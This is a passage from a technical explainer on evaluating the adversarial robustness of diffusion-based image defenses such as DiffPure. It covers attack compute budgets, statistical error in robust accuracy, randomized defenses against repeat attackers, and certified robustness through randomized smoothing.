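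An attacker can start with an early state and keep feeding the published model its own answers until the state is too advanced for the model to continue. The attacker then encrypts that state and submits it. A fixed model fails, but a defender who can compute after seeing the question can continue the calculation on the encrypted state. If training took a trillion steps, the defender would need about a million more steps to answer, ignoring smaller factors, and could withstand attackers who used about as much computation as training did. This is a large advantage, but the attacker's computation grows only as the square of the defender's, far more slowly than the exponential gap in encryption.

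Gluch and colleagues also show that this advantage does not carry over to classification, where every input has exactly one correct label. The developer can instead publish an ordinary classifier with a rule, fixed in advance, that repeats the extra computation and flags inputs on which the resulting label differs from the classifier's. The total computation is about the same. The rule would fail on tasks with many acceptable answers, because a disagreement wouldn't prove that either answer was wrong. DiffPure labels images, so the proof gives no reason to expect purifying each image to give more robustness than an ordinary classifier with such a rule could.

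## What can an evaluator claim who cannot afford the full attack?

DiffPure has no proof of hardness, so evidence about its robustness must come from running attacks, and evaluators need enough computation to run them. Under the evaluation guidelines, the attacker has unlimited time, but many evaluators have only a few graphics cards and limited time. Du and colleagues had twelve cards for their CIFAR-10 work, and one experiment on 510 images took nine days.

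An evaluator without enough compute for the full attack can still show that a defense is weak, because an adversarial example is equally valid whether it was found on a laptop or a cluster. Showing that a defense is strong is harder, and what the evaluator can claim depends on which parts of the attack they cut.

### Fewer steps, samples or images

The computation for an evaluation is a product:

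images × PGD steps × EOT samples × 4 runs per gradient

Attacking 510 images with 100 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples takes about 4 million runs of DiffPure. With too few PGD steps, the attack stops before it finds the most damaging alteration. With too few EOT samples, the gradient is noisier and more steps go in useless directions. Both cuts tend to make the defense look more robust than it is, and the evaluator can't tell from the result by how much.

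Testing fewer images can push the figure in either direction, but the likely size of the error is known if the evaluator picks the images at random. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Du and colleagues report 42.75% on 510 CIFAR-10 images, with a standard error of 2.2 points, and 22% on 100 ImageNet images, with a standard error of 4.1 points. The true value under the same attack usually lies within two standard errors, so the ranges are roughly 38% to 47% and 14% to 30%. Cutting the CIFAR-10 standard error to one point would take about 2,450 images, which would take a month to attack at 18 minutes each.

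Suppose an evaluator has only a tenth of the computation needed to run the full attack on 510 images. They could run it on 51 images, with a standard error of 6.9 points, or run 10 steps on all 510, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 51-image test is better because the evaluator can calculate and report its main error. The 10-step attack would probably overstate robustness by an unknown amount, because in the one attack that Du and colleagues plotted, the loss kept rising until about step 20.

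Repeating a test on the same images doesn't measure the error that comes from the choice of images. In three trials on one set of 60 images, Du and colleagues got robust accuracies of 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%, a standard deviation of 1.67 points. But the choice of 60 images alone gives a standard error of 6.4 points, so a reader who took 1.67 points as the whole uncertainty would be far too confident.

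Comparisons between attacks need fewer images if both attacks use the same ones. The exact-gradient attack left 218 of the 510 images correctly labeled and the surrogate attack left 258, a difference of 7.8 points. With different images for each attack, the standard error of that difference would be 3.1 points. With shared images, only those where the attacks disagree affect the difference. If there were 60 of these, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. Evaluators can make comparisons much more reliable without extra computation by publishing the result for each image.

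### Lucky runs

With a randomized defense, an evaluator also has to decide when an attack has succeeded. Suppose DiffPure labels an image correctly in 97% of runs and the attack makes no progress at all. If the evaluator checks the label once after each of 100 PGD steps and stops at the first error, the chance of recording a success is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Du and colleagues avoided this by separating the attack from its validation, which retested the saved images with new random numbers. They plotted the attacker's loss for one image, and it was much lower at the defense's first error than later in the attack. The image saved at that error was therefore a poor adversarial example, and continuing the attack produced a better one.

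Luck can affect the result again if the evaluator saves many versions of each image, tests each a few times and keeps the one that does best. The evaluator should choose a version by its loss during the attack and use fresh runs only for the final test. Du and colleagues chose 50 runs per image after finding that the results varied less than with one. In the trials on 60 images, the standard deviation was 5.36 points with single runs. Because the altered images are saved, anyone who doubts the choice of 50 can retest them without repeating the attack.

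### Attackers who try again

Averaging over 50 runs answers the question of whether the defense usually gets an image wrong. Some attackers need it to be wrong only once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who keeps submitting the same image to a defense that draws new noise each time. If the defense is right with probability p on each try, it is right on all N tries with probability

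pᴺ

If a defense classifies an image correctly in 97% of runs, an attacker who submits the image 20 times has a 46% chance of getting at least one error. A defense that always uses the same noise gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, even with 100 copies per vote, while the accuracy of a version with fixed noise stayed level.

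Two defenses with the same single-run accuracy can perform very differently against this attacker. Suppose one always labels only the same half of the images correctly, and the other has a 50% chance of labeling each image correctly on each run. Both score 50% on one run, but after ten tries the first still scores 50% and the second scores about 0.1%.

A lucky run therefore counts if the real system draws fresh noise and lets people resubmit. The evaluator should then state the number of tries, since the operator may be able to cap it. Fifty validation runs are too few to rule out this attack. Even if all 50 are correct, the error rate per run could be as high as 6%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. At that rate, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed 71% of the time.

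Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness makes evaluation harder because it prevents a quick check of whether the loss is smooth and interferes with gradient-free attacks, which are among the best tests for gradient masking. They recommend evaluating a version with fixed noise as well. When they tested DiffPure with a PGD attack from AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise.

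They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning. But stronger attacks later reduced the randomized version's robust accuracy to about 42%, so both of their figures reflect the weakness of the attack more than the source of the robustness. They also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only randomness, although the usual version adds more noise at every cleaning step, so it's unclear whether their version was fully deterministic.

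Fixing the noise is still a useful test for an evaluator with little computation. The attack no longer needs to average over 20 runs, so an 18-minute attack takes about 54 seconds. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend this test and say that an attack is probably not working properly if it fails even with the randomness disabled.

A fixed-noise defense also allows a search without gradients. Lucas and colleagues take a slice of one to six dimensions from the space of possible alterations, test a grid of points in it, and check whether PGD finds adversarial examples in the same slice. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense already known to mask its gradients. Among the images that at least one method showed to be vulnerable, a single run of PGD found adversarial examples for 63% and the grid for 95%. On an undefended classifier, the figures were 92% and 98%.

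At 0.14 seconds per run on DiffPure, their one-dimensional grid of 1,001 points would take a little over two minutes per image. Their six-dimensional grid of up to 9⁶ = 531,441 points would take up to about 20 hours.

### Giving every defense the same attack compute

Some evaluators compare defenses by using the same amount of computation to attack each one. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, for a defense loosely modeled on biological vision. The defense describes each small patch of an image by the 50 patterns that match it best, randomly drops about 95% of them, and keeps only the signs of the rest. One network turns this coarse description into an image-sized output, and another classifies that output.

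They estimated the computation for an attack as

cost of one backward pass × steps × restarts × EOT samples

A backward pass through the new defense took 5.4 times as much computation as one through the adversarially trained classifiers used for comparison. The attack on the classifiers used 100 steps and 50 restarts, or 5,000 passes. The attack on the new defense used 20 steps and 40 samples, or 800 passes, which took as much computation as 4,320 passes through a classifier. The new defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 39.53%, against 42% to 46% for the classifiers.

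Matching the computation spent on attacks keeps a defense from looking better than its rivals merely because its developers attacked it less. But it can also favor slow defenses. The slowest defense in Croce and colleagues' retest took 518 times as long to run as its classifier. A budget of 5,000 passes through the classifier would allow only about 10 passes through that defense, too few for one PGD step with 20 samples, so the defense would probably look robust because it is slow.

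Bakiskan and colleagues partly addressed this by increasing their attack's budget. Using 100 steps instead of 20 lowered robust accuracy to 38.93%, and using more samples or restarts lowered it by less. A still larger budget for the same attack wouldn't have lowered accuracy much further.

The choice of attack mattered far more. The 39.53% came from a transfer attack, which crafted images on a related model whose middle network had learned to reconstruct the original picture. Their best white-box attack, with the same numbers of steps and samples, left robust accuracy at 61.28%. An evaluator who had tried only the white-box attack would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 21.75 points.

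A white-box attacker knows more than one using a transfer attack and should do at least as well, so this result suggests that the white-box gradients were poor. Bakiskan and colleagues call for more work on adaptive attacks against such defenses. Their figure is best read as an upper bound that an attack with better gradients might lower.

### Testing whether the attack has leveled off

An evaluator can learn more by plotting robust accuracy against computation than by reporting one number. The guidelines recommend making this plot for at least a few images and running more iterations if the curve hasn't leveled off. They also suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack improves. By their estimate, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations.

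The plot needs little extra computation. With a fixed step size, a 200-step attack passes through the results of the shorter attacks on its way, so the evaluator can save the images at 25, 50 and 100 steps and validate them all afterward. Here are invented results for two defenses, each tested on 100 images:

| PGD steps | Defense C | Defense D |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58% | 81% |
| 50 | 49% | 72% |
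| 100 | 46% | 61% |
| 200 | 46% | 49% |

A paper that printed only the last row would make these defenses look almost equally robust. For C, the evaluator can report robust accuracy of about 46% under this attack, with a standard error of 5 points, and say that doubling the steps made no difference. For D, they can say that robust accuracy is at most about 49%, but that D's robustness is not established, because accuracy was still falling when the budget ran out.

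Even C's result leaves some uncertainty. If none of the 46 surviving images failed when the steps doubled, the same rule of thumb implies that up to about 6% of such images might still fail in a larger sample, which would lower robust accuracy by about 3 points. An evaluator who lacks the compute to double the steps for every image can double them for the survivors alone.

A flat curve shows that one attack has stopped improving, perhaps because its gradients are useless. The guidelines suggest several checks for this, and some need only a few images. One is to allow a very large perturbation, which should reduce accuracy to random guessing, since an attacker who can change each pixel by half the color range can turn any image solid gray. If accuracy stays high, the attack is faulty. An evaluator can also run attacks that don't use gradients, and should keep the noise fixed when doing so.

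Running the faster surrogate attack first can save computation as well as provide a comparison. At 4 minutes per image, it takes 34 hours on 510 images. If 258 survive, attacking only those with exact gradients takes another 77 hours, for a total of 111 hours instead of the 153 needed to attack all 510 that way. The evaluator counts an image as broken if either attack succeeds on it, as the guidelines recommend. This count is valid only if the evaluator checks the surrogate's images on the full-length defense, because the shortened version may make different mistakes.

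Readers can check the claim only if the report also lists the number of steps, step size, EOT samples and validation runs, and explains how the evaluator chose them. Giving the total compute in runs of the defense as well as hours lets someone with different hardware judge what a stronger test would take.

### Certificates

Randomized smoothing can guarantee a minimum robust accuracy without any attack. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combine it with a diffusion model. The procedure for one image is:

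1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every color value.
2. Clean the noisy image with a single call to the diffusion network, and classify the result.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times for a CIFAR-10 image and count the labels.
4. Use the counts to calculate a cautious lower estimate, p, of how often the most common label would come up over all possible noise.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the most common label can't change if the attacker moves the image by less than

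R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal variable has probability p of falling below that point. For example, if σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.5. The proof works because a small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and a large majority for one label can't disappear. The proof holds for any classifier and any attacker, regardless of compute budget.

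Using fewer samples does much less harm in certification than in an attack. If σ is 0.25 and every sample gets the same label, 100,000 samples certify a radius of about 0.95, 1,000 samples about 0.62, and 100 samples about 0.38. The certified radius shrinks but the guarantee stays valid, whereas using too few samples in an attack can make a weak defense look strong.

Each certificate relies on random sampling, so it has a small chance of being wrong. Carlini and colleagues follow Cohen and colleagues' procedure but don't state the error probability they allowed. Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1% per image, which would mean at most about ten false certificates on average across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. When the system is in use, it takes a vote over fewer samples and gives no label if the top two are too close.

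The main limitation is the size of the certified change. R limits the straight-line (ℓ₂) distance between two images, calculated by squaring the change to every color value, adding the squares and taking the square root. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74. The table shows Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for the larger of the two classifiers they tested, after they had adapted it to denoised images, with each distance converted into the largest change that the certificate allows to every value at once:

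| Certified distance | Equivalent change to every value | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 79.3% |
| 0.50 | 2.3/255 | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 3.5/255 | 48.7% |
| 1.00 | 4.6/255 | 35.5% |

Each row uses whichever of three noise levels worked best, and no single level achieves all four figures. None of the certificates in the table reaches 8/255. More recently, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reported higher certified accuracy for this kind of defense.

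A certificate also takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100, a data-center graphics card. At that rate, the 100,000 samples for one certificate take about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set takes about two weeks. This is feasible because they clean each sample in one step. They also found one step more accurate than the usual many-step process, which adds fresh noise at each step. With DiffPure's hundred steps, 100,000 samples would take nearly four hours per image on Du and colleagues' hardware, far longer than the exact-gradient attack.

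The same theorem applies to DiffPure if its operator takes a majority vote over many runs, since DiffPure also adds noise, cleans the image and classifies it. But it adds too little noise for a useful certificate at the usual limit of 8/255. On a color scale from 0 to 1, its noise is equivalent to a σ of about 0.17. Even if all 100,000 runs agreed, the certified distance would be about 0.64, which is equivalent to changing every color value by roughly 3/255. An evaluator of DiffPure therefore has to rely on attacks at the usual limit.

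Lucas and colleagues advise fixing the noise, but this removes the certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise can design an image for those samples. In their experiments, PGD did about equally well against fixed-noise and fresh-noise smoothing once each vote used at least five samples. An evaluator can therefore attack the fixed-noise version to look for weaknesses, but has to calculate any certificate with fresh noise.
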